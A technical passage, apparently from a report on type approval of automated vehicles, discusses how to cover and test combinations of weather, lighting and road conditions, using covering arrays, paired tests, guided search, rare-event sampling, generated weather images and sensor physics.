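Whether testing pairs or triples is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. In studies from 1999 to 2004, NIST found that most software failures depended on one or two factors, and progressively fewer on three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* attributes all or nearly all failures to between one and six factors. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reported that two factors were enough to cause 70 to 95 per cent of failures.

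NIST concludes that testing all four-way to six-way combinations of factors can be almost as good as exhaustive testing, though without a guarantee. The evidence comes from conventional software. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies of medical devices, a browser, a server, a NASA database, network security and a module that prevents aircraft collisions. In each study, the largest number of factors needed to trigger a failure was between four and six. Researchers had planted the errors in the aircraft module, while the others had occurred naturally. Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

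The pattern in such software plausibly arises because programmers write decisions with two or three conditions, seldom with ten, so a fault usually appears when only a few inputs take particular values. A trained neural network's decisions are not written as explicit conditions. The network combines the effects of thousands of pixels, so small contributions from the sun, the background, the clothing and a dirty lens might together push a pedestrian's detection score below the threshold, even though no two of them would do so alone.

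NIST's *Autonomous Systems* nevertheless recommends counting combinations of factors for automated vehicles. Its example of a rare failure is a fatal crash in which a car hit a white truck against a brightly lit sky. The truck's height and its angle to the car also mattered, so tests that covered every pair of these four factors could have missed the failure. NIST also cites experiments by Klück and colleagues (2023) with automated driving functions. Tests that covered every combination of three factors found every type of fault on the researchers' list, but random tests did not always do so. This supports covering combinations of three, although the researchers had defined the faults in advance.

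The IIHS experiment with reflective clothing is more relevant because it tested whole cars with their perception software. For the Mazda and the Honda, the effect of clothing depended on the street lighting, so varying two factors was enough to expose a weakness. But the researchers kept most other conditions constant, so they could not have noticed a fault that appears only when five factors combine.

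The six-factor limit is thus a reasonable working assumption for the conventional parts of an automated driving system (ADS), but it is unproven for learned perception. Covering all six-way combinations of the eight factors would take at least 4,096 tests, which only a simulator could run in a reasonable time. One test per combination may be enough for a conventional program, which usually gives the same output for the same input. But a vehicle that fails only in some runs may well pass its single test of a dangerous combination, and that combination would then count as covered.

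### Common conditions and rare ones

Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial selection for learned systems because its results are not representative. In his example, an image classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94 per cent on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on 100 cats and 900 dogs. The true figure for the mixture of cats and dogs in Germany is 90.7 per cent. Similarly, a covering array based on the table would include low sun ahead in about a quarter of its tests, far more often than it occurs in real driving.

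Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to each class of situations in the ODD and drawing tests according to those probabilities. The modeller specifies how often each value occurs and how the factors depend on each other, for example that skiers are rare in hot, dry regions, and algorithms calculate the remaining probabilities. Wiesbrock demonstrates the approach for automatic trains.

The objection is right when the goal is to estimate overall accuracy, but it is less convincing when the goal is to find rare failures. If low sun over standing water occurs in one hour in 10,000, as assumed earlier, representative tests will almost never include it. An assessor can use an unrepresentative suite and weight the results afterwards, as the two testers in Wiesbrock's example could have done. Weighting works only for combinations that have been tested at least once, so the assessor has to use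 the covering array first.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, include probability in their coverage measure. They divide the range of each parameter into sections, test one value from each section and count the probability of the whole section as covered. They suggest 99.73 per cent as one possible threshold, which is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean.

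This threshold is too lenient for rare conditions. The remaining 0.27 per cent corresponds to 27 hours in 10,000, so a suite could omit 27 conditions that each occur for one hour in 10,000, including low sun over standing water, and still pass. Omitting a deadly condition lowers the score no more than omitting a harmless one of the same frequency. A better criterion would weight each condition by its frequency multiplied by the harm it might cause, although harm is harder to estimate than frequency.

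Weissensteiner and Stettinger add a limit on how much values can vary within each section. Without it, one manufacturer could claim full coverage with a few wide sections while another tested many narrow ones. They also report that Mori and colleagues found that some ways of dividing parameters into sections were inadequate for validating perception. Weissensteiner and Stettinger's own example covers two traffic situations at one junction. It describes them by another road user's speed, heading, lateral position and time offset, but doesn't include weather.

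The method so far treats parameters as independent, so it would give too little weight to combinations that tend to occur together, such as glare and standing water. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider such links almost impossible for experts to define beforehand. They instead derive the ODD from recorded operating points and count a new condition as inside if it lies close enough to them. This captures which conditions occur together, but the ODD may exclude a combination that nobody recorded, even though the vehicle could still meet it on the road.

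### What the next recording may bring

The Good–Turing estimate, introduced earlier for test hours, also works for recordings. Suppose a manufacturer sorts 4,000 recordings by the eight factors in the table. If 12 combinations occur exactly once, the chance that the next recording contains a new combination is about 12/4,000, or 0.3 per cent.

If one of the 4,000 recordings is removed at random, the chance that its combination does not occur among the other 3,999 is 12 in 4,000, because only 12 recordings have a combination that no other recording has. The next recording is in much the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it has a new combination is about the same.

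A manufacturer could truthfully quote either this figure or a count of combinations from the same data, and this figure can look far better. The 4,000 recordings can include at most 4,000 of the 65,536 combinations, or about 6 per cent. Yet 99.7 per cent of future recordings will probably contain no new combination, because a small share of the combinations makes up nearly all driving.

A chance of 0.3 per cent is still large for safety purposes, at 30 times the frequency of low sun over standing water in the earlier example. The estimate does not identify the missing combinations, and it depends on how finely the conditions are divided into bins. With only two kinds of weather and two kinds of road, probably no combination would occur exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles the recordings, which is false if the manufacturer recorded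 only in summer but sells the car for use in winter as well.

De Gelder and colleagues mention a measure by Hauer and colleagues that estimates the number of scenario types testing has not yet addressed, rather than the probability of those types.

### Traffic as a graph, and situation coverage

Tables of factors become awkward when the number of road users varies. The number of distances between cars, for example, rises from one in a scene with two cars to 45 in a scene with ten. Engineers currently count factors singly or in combinations of two or three, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026). The paper instead represents each scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and a line between two nodes records that one leads, follows, drives alongside or approaches the other.

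An engineer then draws small graphs of typical situations, such as two cars in one lane and a third in the next. A program searches recorded or simulated scenes for these patterns and calculates what share of the road users it can match. For situations nobody has drawn, a neural network converts each scene's graph into a point, so that similar scenes lie close together and unusual ones lie farther away.

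This method can find gaps in the traffic situation *s* that a table would miss, but it does not include the conditions *c*. The nodes record lanes, positions, speeds and types of road user, so the same scene would give the same graph in sunshine and in fog. Mühlenstädt and Bause allow users to add attributes, so an assessor could attach the weather to each scene and count how often each pattern occurs under each condition.

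Situation coverage counts the different arrangements in which a test has placed the vehicle. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measured it on a simulated 99 m straight road with one to five pedestrians. Some pedestrians moved at random, while others chose when to cross based on the vehicle's position. A test ended and counted as interesting when a pedestrian entered the vehicle's path while the vehicle could still avoid a collision.

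In tests with few pedestrians, pedestrians that made better decisions produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage, because the tests ended sooner and generated fewer arrangements. High situation coverage can therefore result from many harmless variations, such as pedestrians who walk along the pavement and never cross. To be useful for context-dependent behaviour, the measure should count only situations in which a failure would matter.

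Some measures combine several counts in one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), for tests in simulated worlds, adds the coverage of single features, such as operating conditions and types of interaction, to the coverage of selected pairs:

coverage = *α* × (weighted average for single features) + (1 − *α*) × (coverage of pairs)

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. With *α* = 0.5, a suite that includes every feature but only 40 per cent of the pairs scores 70 per cent, and so does a suite with 80 per cent of the features and 60 per cent of the pairs. The first suite has missed most pairs and the second has missed some features altogether, so an assessor needs both components as well as the total.

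### Measures inside the system

All these measures count what happens around the vehicle, but software engineers can also measure how much of its software the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of program lines that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes of the program's decisions that occur in the tests. Full branch coverage requires each "if" to be true in one test and false in another. For critical aviation software, engineers use a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, which also requires them to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision. NIST notes that this work typically takes 85 to 90 per cent or more of the software budget.

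The faulty program shows the limit of these measures. If its rules for the camera and the radar are separate decisions, one test in glare on a dry road and one over standing water under cloud make each rule true once and false once. This gives 100 per cent branch coverage, and it also meets the aviation criterion because each decision has only one condition. Neither test makes both rules true at once, but pairwise coverage of glare and water would have required a test with both.

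Code coverage can still help check the list of conditions. NIST argues that if a suite includes all combinations up to the chosen order and some branches have not run, the list probably lacks a factor or has badly chosen bins. For example, a branch for ice that never runs would show that the list left out frozen roads.

A coarser measure is how many operating modes, and transitions between them, the tests have triggered. An ADS might have modes for normal driving, driving at reduced speed, stopping and standing still. These four modes allow up to 12 direct transitions, and a log can show which of them the tests have triggered and under what conditions. An authority could see, for instance, that the vehicle had stopped for heavy rain but never for a blinded camera. This requires access to the system's internal records, since different modes may look the same from outside the vehicle.

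The count includes only transitions that the designers planned. In San Antonio, the driverless taxi slowed down for the flooded road but did not stop. If the design had no transition from slowing to stopping for water on fast roads, tests could have exercised every planned transition and still missed the defect. To find such a gap, the assessor would have to compare the list of transitions with a list of the dangers in the ODD.

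Neural networks need a different measure because their behaviour depends almost entirely on numbers learned from data rather than on branches in the code. In neuron coverage, a neuron counts as covered if at least one test input activates it. Wiesbrock describes later variants based on how strongly a neuron responds compared with its neighbours, or on whether groups of neurons representing simple features influence those representing complex ones.

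The evidence that these measures predict faults is weak. NIST considers it "far from clear" that neuron coverage has a significant relationship with correctness and safety, and compares it to statement coverage, a poor measure of thoroughness even in ordinary software. Wiesbrock thinks such tests can indicate systematic errors but cannot prove that a system is good enough for its purpose. For example, images of a pedestrian in dark clothes and a road sign with reflective strips might together activate all the neurons involved, yet the network could still fail to recognise a pedestrian wearing reflective strips. Neuron coverage may help developers choose additional images, but an approval authority has no good reason to accept a coverage percentage as evidence of safety.

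### A criterion that an authority could use

A threshold such as "95 per cent coverage" is meaningless without a list of what must be covered. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* gives a nearly complete specification. It requires a minimum number of tests for each selected class of situations, tests at the edges of the bins, and tests of all pairs or triples of the factors that influence the result. It also recommends Wilson intervals, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a success rate.

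The same work suggests using known relationships to order conditions by difficulty, for example that lower friction is at least as demanding as higher friction. This can reduce the number of braking tests, but it is risky for perception. A tester who assumed that a reflective jacket always makes a pedestrian easier to detect would have skipped the test in which the Mazda did worse with the jacket than with plain black clothes.

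For the pedestrian crossing, an authority could start with the eight factors in the table, each with four values. It might require tests to cover every combination of values for the three factors it considers most dangerous together, such as sun, road surface and clothing, and every pair of values from any two of the eight factors. The three factors have 64 combinations, and a suitable set of 64 tests can also include all 448 pairs. Repeating each test five times makes 320 runs.

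If the vehicle passes every run, the strength of the evidence about a condition depends on how many runs include it. In an array where every pair occurs equally often, the lower limits of the 95 per cent Wilson intervals for the pass rate are as follows.

| Condition | Runs, all passed | Lower limit of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One exact combination of all eight values | 5 | 57% |
| Low sun ahead over standing water | 20 | 84% |
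| Low sun ahead | 80 | 95% |

The limits for the pair and for the single condition apply only to the array's mixture of other conditions, so the authority would have to reweight them for real traffic. Even then, 20 successful runs are far fewer than the 3,000 needed to show that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 is fatal. The suite would probably expose a vehicle that often fails in low sun over standing water, but not one that fails there once in 500 runs.

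Testers should therefore use the weights to decide which combinations get additional runs. A combination that is fairly common and potentially fatal might need 300 repeats, while five could be enough for worn lane markings in thin fog. De Gelder and colleagues leave suitable thresholds to future work and expect them to depend on the context. Until regulators set thresholds, an authority can at least require the manufacturer to submit its factors, bins, order of combination, weights and repeats along with the coverage percentage. It can also require a list of every combination the tests left out.

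## How can tests be generated that find these behaviours?

A coverage measure counts combinations of factors that are already on a list. Testers also have to decide which factors to list and which of several thousand untested combinations to run first. They can use four families of methods. Hazard analysis derives dangerous conditions from the design of the system and the physics of its sensors. Paired tests compare the same traffic under two conditions. Guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Rare-event sampling estimates how often a known danger leads to harm.

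### Hazard analysis

According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires developers to identify a system's insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and clause 8 covers changes to the system that reduce the risk. For the clause 7 analysis, the analyst needs a description of the sensors, the software and the operational design domain (ODD), but not a vehicle. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The system works as intended on a straight road, but it is late to detect a slower vehicle ahead on a bend.

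The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) sets out a procedure in five steps. Applied to radar waves that bounce off the road, it works roughly like this:

1. Describe the disturbance. The radar signal from a vehicle ahead fades at certain distances.
2. Build a physical model. Some waves travel directly between the radar and the vehicle, and others bounce off the road. If the radar is at height *h*₁ and the reflecting point at height *h*₂, a distance *D* away, the bounced path is longer by about 2*h*₁*h*₂/*D*. The bounce also inverts the wave, so the two waves weaken each other most when this difference is a whole number of wavelengths.
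3. List the factors that change the values in the model. The car's load changes the height of the radar, for example, and standing water reflects more strongly than rough asphalt.
4. Set a range for each factor.
5. Combine these factors with a traffic situation. In the association's scenario, the automated vehicle approaches a stationary vehicle at constant speed.

With a wavelength of 3.9 mm, typical of car radar, and the radar and target both 0.5 m above the road, the signal is weakest at about 128, 64, 43 and 32 m. A tester who checked detection only at 37 m would find a strong signal and miss these weak points. The constant-speed approach takes the radar through all these distances in one run.

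To keep the number of tests manageable, the association arranges disturbing factors in rows and physical principles in columns. It treats factors in the same column as interchangeable, so a tester may choose any one whose range covers the ODD. This assumption is reasonable for the signal that reaches the sensor, but less so for the software that interprets it. For example, fog and a coat the same colour as the background both reduce contrast, but a neural network trained on many foggy images may detect a person in fog and still miss one wearing such a coat.

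System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the system's actions instead of its sensors. The analyst takes an action such as braking and asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, perform it, perform it too early or too late, or end it too soon. At the pedestrian crossing, for example, it is dangerous not to brake when somebody is in front of the vehicle. The analyst then works backwards to possible causes. For the faulty program described earlier, the analyst would ask when the software uses neither sensor, which leads directly to glare over standing water. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes research that applied STPA to lane-keeping assistance under various triggering conditions.

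Each condition found in this way still has to be turned into a test. Shinde and colleagues combine 21 driving behaviours, such as changing lanes or avoiding pedestrians, with the conditions in the ODD to produce families of scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* converts triggering conditions, such as hidden objects and narrow passages, into layouts that a simulator can run. It represents the surroundings as symbols on a grid, which works better for obstructions than for glare.

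The analysis can stop when every dangerous action has at least one possible cause and a test, and every marked cell in the matrix has either a test or a reason for leaving it out. It will miss behaviour that has no visible reason in the design. For example, the association's matrix for cameras rates a reflector on an animal's collar as having a small effect. If testers had assumed the same about pedestrians, they would have given low priority to tests with reflective strips, in which the Mazda did not brake.

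### Two hundred pairs

A paired test needs a set of traffic scenarios, two conditions and a rule for passing. Suppose a tester runs 200 scenarios in dry daylight and again in low sun on a wet road, with these results:

| | Passes in low sun on a wet road | Fails in low sun on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in dry daylight | 187 | 9 |
| Fails in dry daylight | 1 | 3 |

McNemar's test uses only the ten scenarios whose result changed. If the conditions made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of at most one head in ten tosses is (1 + 10)/1,024, or 0.0107. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a *p* of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tester had treated the runs as two unrelated sets of 200, with 4 and 12 failures, *p* would have been about 0.07.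 Pairing helps because it removes the effect of some scenarios being harder than others.

The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. Twenty slightly different versions of one crossing are not twenty pieces of evidence.

The statistical test also cannot detect a fault that affects very few scenarios. If five results change and all five are failures in low sun on a wet road, *p* is still 0.06. The tester should therefore repeat every pair whose result changed, whatever *p* is. If one crossing fails ten times out of ten in low sun on a wet road and never in dry daylight, that is enough to show that the conditions affect the result there, regardless of the other 199 scenarios.

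The sun and the road changed at the same time here. Changing them one at a time in the nine scenarios, as one would after a failure in a covering array, takes 18 more runs and can show whether only the combination triggers the failures.

The road also has to be wet enough. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association takes a friction coefficient of 0.3, that of a wet road, as the lowest at which a vehicle remains controllable. At that friction a vehicle can brake at about 3 m/s², half of what the European Commission assumes in its cut-in rule.

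The tester should fix the number of pairs in advance, because stopping as soon as *p* falls below 0.05 would produce too many false alarms. The method misses any behaviour triggered by a condition other than the two being compared, such as fog. It also does not assess the three scenarios that failed in both conditions, which are dangerous even though the conditions made no difference.

### Which differences count as failures

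A vehicle that approaches the crossing at 30 km/h in the wet instead of 40 km/h behaves differently in every pair. If the tester counted any difference as a failure, all 200 scenarios would fail, and the results would not distinguish the nine dangerous ones from the rest. Manufacturers would also have a reason to remove this useful adaptation.

The rule for passing should therefore concern the result. For example, the vehicle might have to stop at least 1 m before the pedestrian's path in both conditions. The tester can separately require the vehicle to adapt to the conditions, for example by setting a maximum approach speed on a wet road.

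A rule that counts only collisions and traffic offences has a different weakness, because a vehicle can pass by ceasing to drive. *ICR-Drive* (2026) took driving software that follows spoken-style instructions and made the instructions ambiguous. One system's infraction score improved by 0.165, but only because the vehicle left its route early and met fewer situations where it could go wrong. A vehicle that parked as soon as it detected glare would do equally well in the 200 scenarios. If the conditions lie within the ODD, the test should also require the vehicle to complete its route.

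### From altered photographs to paired routes

In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule about how two results should relate. It helps when nobody can say exactly what the right result is. For instance, a tester may not know the ideal steering angle for a bend, but can require the angle to stay roughly the same when only the brightness changes.

DeepTest (2018) applied this idea to neural networks for driving by altering the light and weather in images and looking for inconsistent behaviour. DeepRoad, from the same year, used a pair of competing neural networks to generate more realistic weather (*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, 2025). DeepRoad tested the network on separate images, so it could not show whether a steering error would persist. A wrong angle in one image may be harmless if the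 vehicle corrects it a moment later, but even a small error may take the vehicle off the road if it continues.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compares whole drives on 100 pairs of routes built in CARLA, a simulator widely used in driving research. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian. It tests seven learned driving models, running each three times with different random settings.

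The models' success rates were on average 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes than on the ordinary ones. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and a laser scanner, succeeded on 78.5 per cent of the ordinary routes and 61.1 per cent of the altered ones. A rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the altered routes, so nearly all of them could be driven safely.

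In one scenario, a wall blocked the road, in most cases with a full-size picture of a road on it. The models that the researchers examined closely, including TransFuser++, went from nearly perfect scores to zero. An analysis of sensor physics would have correctly predicted that a laser scanner can detect a wall whatever is painted on it. But no model of the sensor could have revealed that the learned software would not react to the wall.

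Gerstenecker and colleagues did not vary the weather, and some of their changes, such as completely blocking the road, altered the traffic situation rather than the conditions. The same design would work with low sun in place of the wall.

### Guided search

In paired tests a tester chooses the conditions, whereas a guided search selects them automatically. Its inputs are a logical scenario with a range for each parameter, a simulator, and a criticality score such as the smallest distance between the vehicle and the pedestrian.

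An evolutionary search might begin by simulating 50 crossings with random values. It keeps the ten in which the vehicle came closest to the pedestrian, mixes and slightly alters their values to produce 50 new crossings, and repeats the process. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to the results so far, then runs the values for which the model predicts a small distance or the prediction is very uncertain. It usually takes fewer runs, which matters when each simulation is slow.

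Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to change the vehicle's surroundings step by step during a run. The algorithm is rewarded for causing a collision and penalised for unlikely changes, so it searches for the most probable way to make the vehicle fail. Koren and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to a simulated vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing.

These searches end when the budget runs out or when the score has not improved for a set number of rounds, so they can end without finding every failure.

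Like extreme value analysis, guided search suits gradual faults, because it can follow a falling score towards the failure. The faulty program's score does not fall before it fails, so random runs are as good as a guided search at finding its fault. If glare covers a tenth of the range for the sun and standing water a tenth of the range for the road, one random run in 100 has both, and 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance of including the combination. It is therefore sensible to use random values in some of the runs of a guided search.

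### Why varying the traffic is not enough

A search can change only the parameters it is given. *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, from ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, describes a search for unknown risks in an automated lane keeping system. The simulator runs many versions of known scenarios, changing parameters such as the curvature of the road. A run might fail if the time to collision drops below one second. Newly found critical scenarios go into a database for later tests.

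In the notation used earlier, such a search examines *R*(*s*, *c*₀) for many traffic situations *s* but only one set of conditions *c*₀. If the vehicle fails only in low sun over standing water and *c*₀ is a dry road at noon, the search will not find the failure however many runs it makes. Good coverage of traffic situations does not help either. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association found that its traffic scenarios cover 99.89 per cent of the scenes in Japanese records of accidents between vehicles, but a tester could run all of them under a grey sky without ever producing glare.

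Adding weather to the parameters creates a new problem, because the search will move towards ice and dense fog, where even a perfect driver might crash. Limiting the values to the ODD removes some of these cases. The tester can also change the score. Let *m*(*s*, *c*) be the vehicle's smallest distance to the pedestrian. The search then looks for the largest value of

*m*(*s*, *c*₀) − *m*(*s*, *c*)

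which is the distance lost when the conditions change and the traffic stays the same. A crossing that is hopeless in all weather scores close to zero, while one that becomes dangerous only in low sun scores highly. Each score takes two runs instead of one, unless the tester has already run the scenario under *c*₀.

Earlier work also combined search with comparison. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* describes DroneMR, which uses evolutionary search and metamorphic relations to test small drones in simulation. It also mentions that Han and Zhou used metamorphic relations to filter false alarms out of automatically generated scenarios.

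### Sampling rare events

A search for failures concentrates on unusual conditions, so the share of its runs that fail does not estimate how often failures would happen on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester needs to know how often each condition *x* occurs in real driving, *p*(*x*), and chooses how often it occurs in the tests, *q*(*x*). Each failure is weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

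Suppose each run represents one hour of driving, and low sun over standing water occurs in one hour in 10,000. The tester puts this condition into half of 1,000 runs, so each failure in those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If five runs end in a fatal collision, all of them in this condition, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0002/1,000, or one death per million hours. This matches the earlier example, where one encounter in 100 was fatal.

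Five collisions give only a rough estimate. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the tester has to observe about 96 collisions, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That would take about 9,600 runs in the dangerous condition, compared with 96 million hours of ordinary driving. It is natural to stop testing once the uncertainty of the estimate falls to a target like this.

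Like any weighting, the method misses failures whose condition never occurs in the tests. Its estimate also depends on *p*(*x*), so if low sun and standing water actually coincide in one hour in 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too low.

Dangerous moments in traffic depend on long sequences of decisions by many drivers, and almost all moments in recorded driving are harmless. A learning algorithm that has to discover dangerous manoeuvres from such data therefore receives hardly any useful examples. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity" (cited in Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the training data and trained simulated drivers on the rest, a method they called dense reinforcement learning. They reported that it made testing 1,000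 to 100,000 times faster, and they used it to test a real automated vehicle on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Because they varied only how other drivers behave, their method would speed up the discovery of a dangerous cut-in but would not produce conditions such as a low sun.

### Weather from generative models

Simulators offer only the conditions their programmers have built in. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added more by placing an image generator between the simulator and the driving software. The simulator draws the road, the generator alters the image to show dusk, a dust storm or autumn, and the software steers in response to the altered image. The simulator then moves the vehicle and draws the next image, so an error can build up until the vehicle leaves its lane, which cannot happen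 in tests on separate photographs.

Generators of this quality take seconds per image, so the researchers trained a faster network for each condition to imitate them. Another program compares the shape of the road before and after the change and rejects images in which, for example, a straight road has become a bend.

The researchers ran 108 simulations, testing four lane-keeping systems in nine conditions with three ways of generating the images. They found 600 failures, 20 times as many as with the simulator's own conditions, while the simulations took only 2 per cent longer. Preparing the experiment required more resources, and the whole evaluation took more than 1,000 hours on graphics processors.

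InterFuser, a city-driving system that combines several sensors, was also tested in the CARLA simulator. The generated conditions led to 25 red-light violations and three collisions that earlier tests had not revealed. This result is more relevant to type approval than the 600 failures of the four lane-keeping systems, because those systems each used a single camera and only had to follow the road.

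Baresi and colleagues excluded changes that should alter how the car drives. Snow, for example, can require a different steering angle because the road is slippery, but their simulator would have kept the friction of a dry road. Excluding such changes avoided counting a necessary adaptation as a fault, but they could not test wet or icy roads properly.

Newer generators can produce combinations of conditions. *RealWeather* (2026) changes the weather in recorded driving videos while keeping the traffic scene, and its examples include dense snowfall with large puddles. The original and altered videos together are close to an ideal paired test for a camera. However, glare in the original video could cause unnatural rain or snow in the altered one until the developers added a further training step. Testers studying low sun should check for this kind of error.

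*ZYT-World* (2026) generates images for up to seven cameras in real time and responds to the vehicle's movements. It can show rain, fog, night and snow, with reflections on the wet road. Its developers describe these examples as representative, not as a statistical evaluation, so the examples do not show how many failures a test using these images would find.

*GraphWorld* (2026) reports results for complete driving models under artificial snow, rain and fog. Its planner had roughly half the collision rate of SparseDrive, an earlier model, in all three. But the test compares planned paths with recorded traffic, so the plan does not affect later camera images. If the planner brakes late, the next image shows the vehicle no closer to a pedestrian than if it had braked on time.

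### Are the failures distinct, realistic and repeatable?

A single fault in the software can cause many test failures. In the three least familiar conditions (dust storm, forest and night), one lane-keeping system had 74 collisions and lane departures when tested with images generated by one method. These occurred in 33 of the track's 40 sections, so many sections had more than one failure, and a single weakness in the software might explain all of them. Developers can check by correcting one fault and repeating the tests. If 500 of 600 failures then disappear, that fault caused those 500.

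Of the three methods, the one that found the most failures also produced the images that human judges rated least realistic. This method edits the whole image in response to an instruction. It produced the 74 failures for the system just mentioned, while a method that repainted only the surroundings and left the road unchanged produced ten. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may mislead the software. Some of the additional failures may therefore be due more to the images than to the vehicle.

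The program that rejects bad images was fairly reliable. It accepted 51 of the 87 image pairs on which the human judges agreed, and the judges considered only three of those 51 invalid. But it checked the shape of the road, not the direction or strength of the sunlight.

None of the studies of generated weather described here reproduced its failures on a real vehicle, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. The failures justify a track test, but an authority could not refuse approval based on them alone.

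*WM-Cov* lists further problems with generated tests, including duplicates, impossible movements and contradictions with the map. It also notes that a collision found with one driving system may not occur with another, because the simulated traffic reacts to the vehicle. An authority therefore cannot assume that failures collected from one manufacturer's tests will work as a standard test for other manufacturers.

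The number of failures does not measure coverage either. A search that finds a collision in low sun after 100 runs and spends the next 900 on small variations of it may report hundreds of failures without a single run in fog. Another search may report none because the vehicle is safe, or because its score led it away from the failures. The tester has to record which combinations of conditions the runs included and calculate the coverage separately. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation and found no standard measures for evaluating the methods and insufficient coverage of conditions specific to an ODD.

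### An order for a fixed budget

Each method needs something that another can supply. Sampling requires a known condition, search requires a list of parameters, and a paired test requires somebody to choose the pair. With a budget of 10,000 simulator runs, a manufacturer could divide the work like this:

| Step | Simulator runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | 0 | Factors, ranges and the correct response in each condition |
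| Covering array, run as pairs | 1,000 | 500 comparisons with dry daylight |
| Guided search, with a quarter of the runs at random | 4,000 | Suspected triggers |
| Repeats with one factor changed at a time | 1,000 | Confirmed triggers |
| Rare-event sampling | 4,000 | Estimated rate of harm |

The covering array is run before the search because the pairs of conditions with the worst results are good starting points. The search then looks for narrow ranges inside the bins, such as when the sun is between 4 and 8 degrees above the horizon. If the search produces 20 suspected triggers, the next 1,000 runs are enough to test five versions of each trigger ten times.

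The developers should correct the confirmed faults before they estimate the remaining risk. They should also run the covering array again after the corrections, because a correction can introduce a new fault. Estimating the risk from low sun over standing water alone takes the 3,000 successful runs calculated earlier, so the 4,000 available are enough for only one such trigger. The developers have to choose the trigger with the greatest product of frequency and possible harm, or ask for a larger budget.

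*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach that supported the approval of BMW's first system that drives by itself while a human remains available to take over. The approach combines hazard scenarios with planned experiments and statistical learning, and it quantifies the uncertainty in each hazard scenario.

The technical service can check the result with far fewer runs. Sixty track runs are enough to test six triggers, with five runs in the dangerous condition and five matching runs in good conditions for each. The manufacturer could propose three triggers, and the technical service could choose the other three from the combinations that the manufacturer's tests left out. If a vehicle fails under glare in the simulator but passes on the track, the testers have to find out whether the simulated glare was too strong or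 the real glare too weak.

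## Can simulators and test tracks reproduce the conditions that matter?

When a vehicle fails under simulated glare but passes under real glare, testers can tell which result to trust only if they know how closely each setting resembles a low sun on the road. The resemblance depends on the condition and the sensor. Most automated vehicles combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the same weather affects the three quite differently.

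### What weather does to each sensor

Fog scatters light, so a camera loses contrast with distance. Meteorologists define visibility, *V*, as the distance at which about 5 per cent of an object's contrast remains. At a distance *d*, the remaining share is:

e^(−3*d*/*V*)

In fog with a visibility of 50 m, a pedestrian 30 m away has about 17 per cent of the contrast they would have in clear air. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so if fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, less than 3 per cent of the normal return arrives. Droplets also reflect part of the pulse straight back, which may make the lidar report points in empty air. Fog barely affects radar, because radar waves are about 4 mm long and the droplets are only a few hundredths of a millimetre across. Raindrops are large enough to weaken the signal, and in rain of 50 mm per hour the radar echo from a car 100 m away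 loses somewhat more than half its power.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | What the simulator has to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | loses contrast | loses most of its return, reports false points | hardly changes | loss with distance and light scattered back |
| Rain | drops on the glass distort the image | weaker returns | weaker echoes, water film on the cover | drops in the air and water on the sensor |
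| Spray from traffic | loses sight of the vehicle ahead | may report the cloud as an object | changes little | a cloud that depends on speed, tyres and water depth |
| Snow | lane markings disappear, snow covers the lens | reports flakes as points | wet snow on the cover blocks the signal | falling snow, lying snow and build-up on the sensor |
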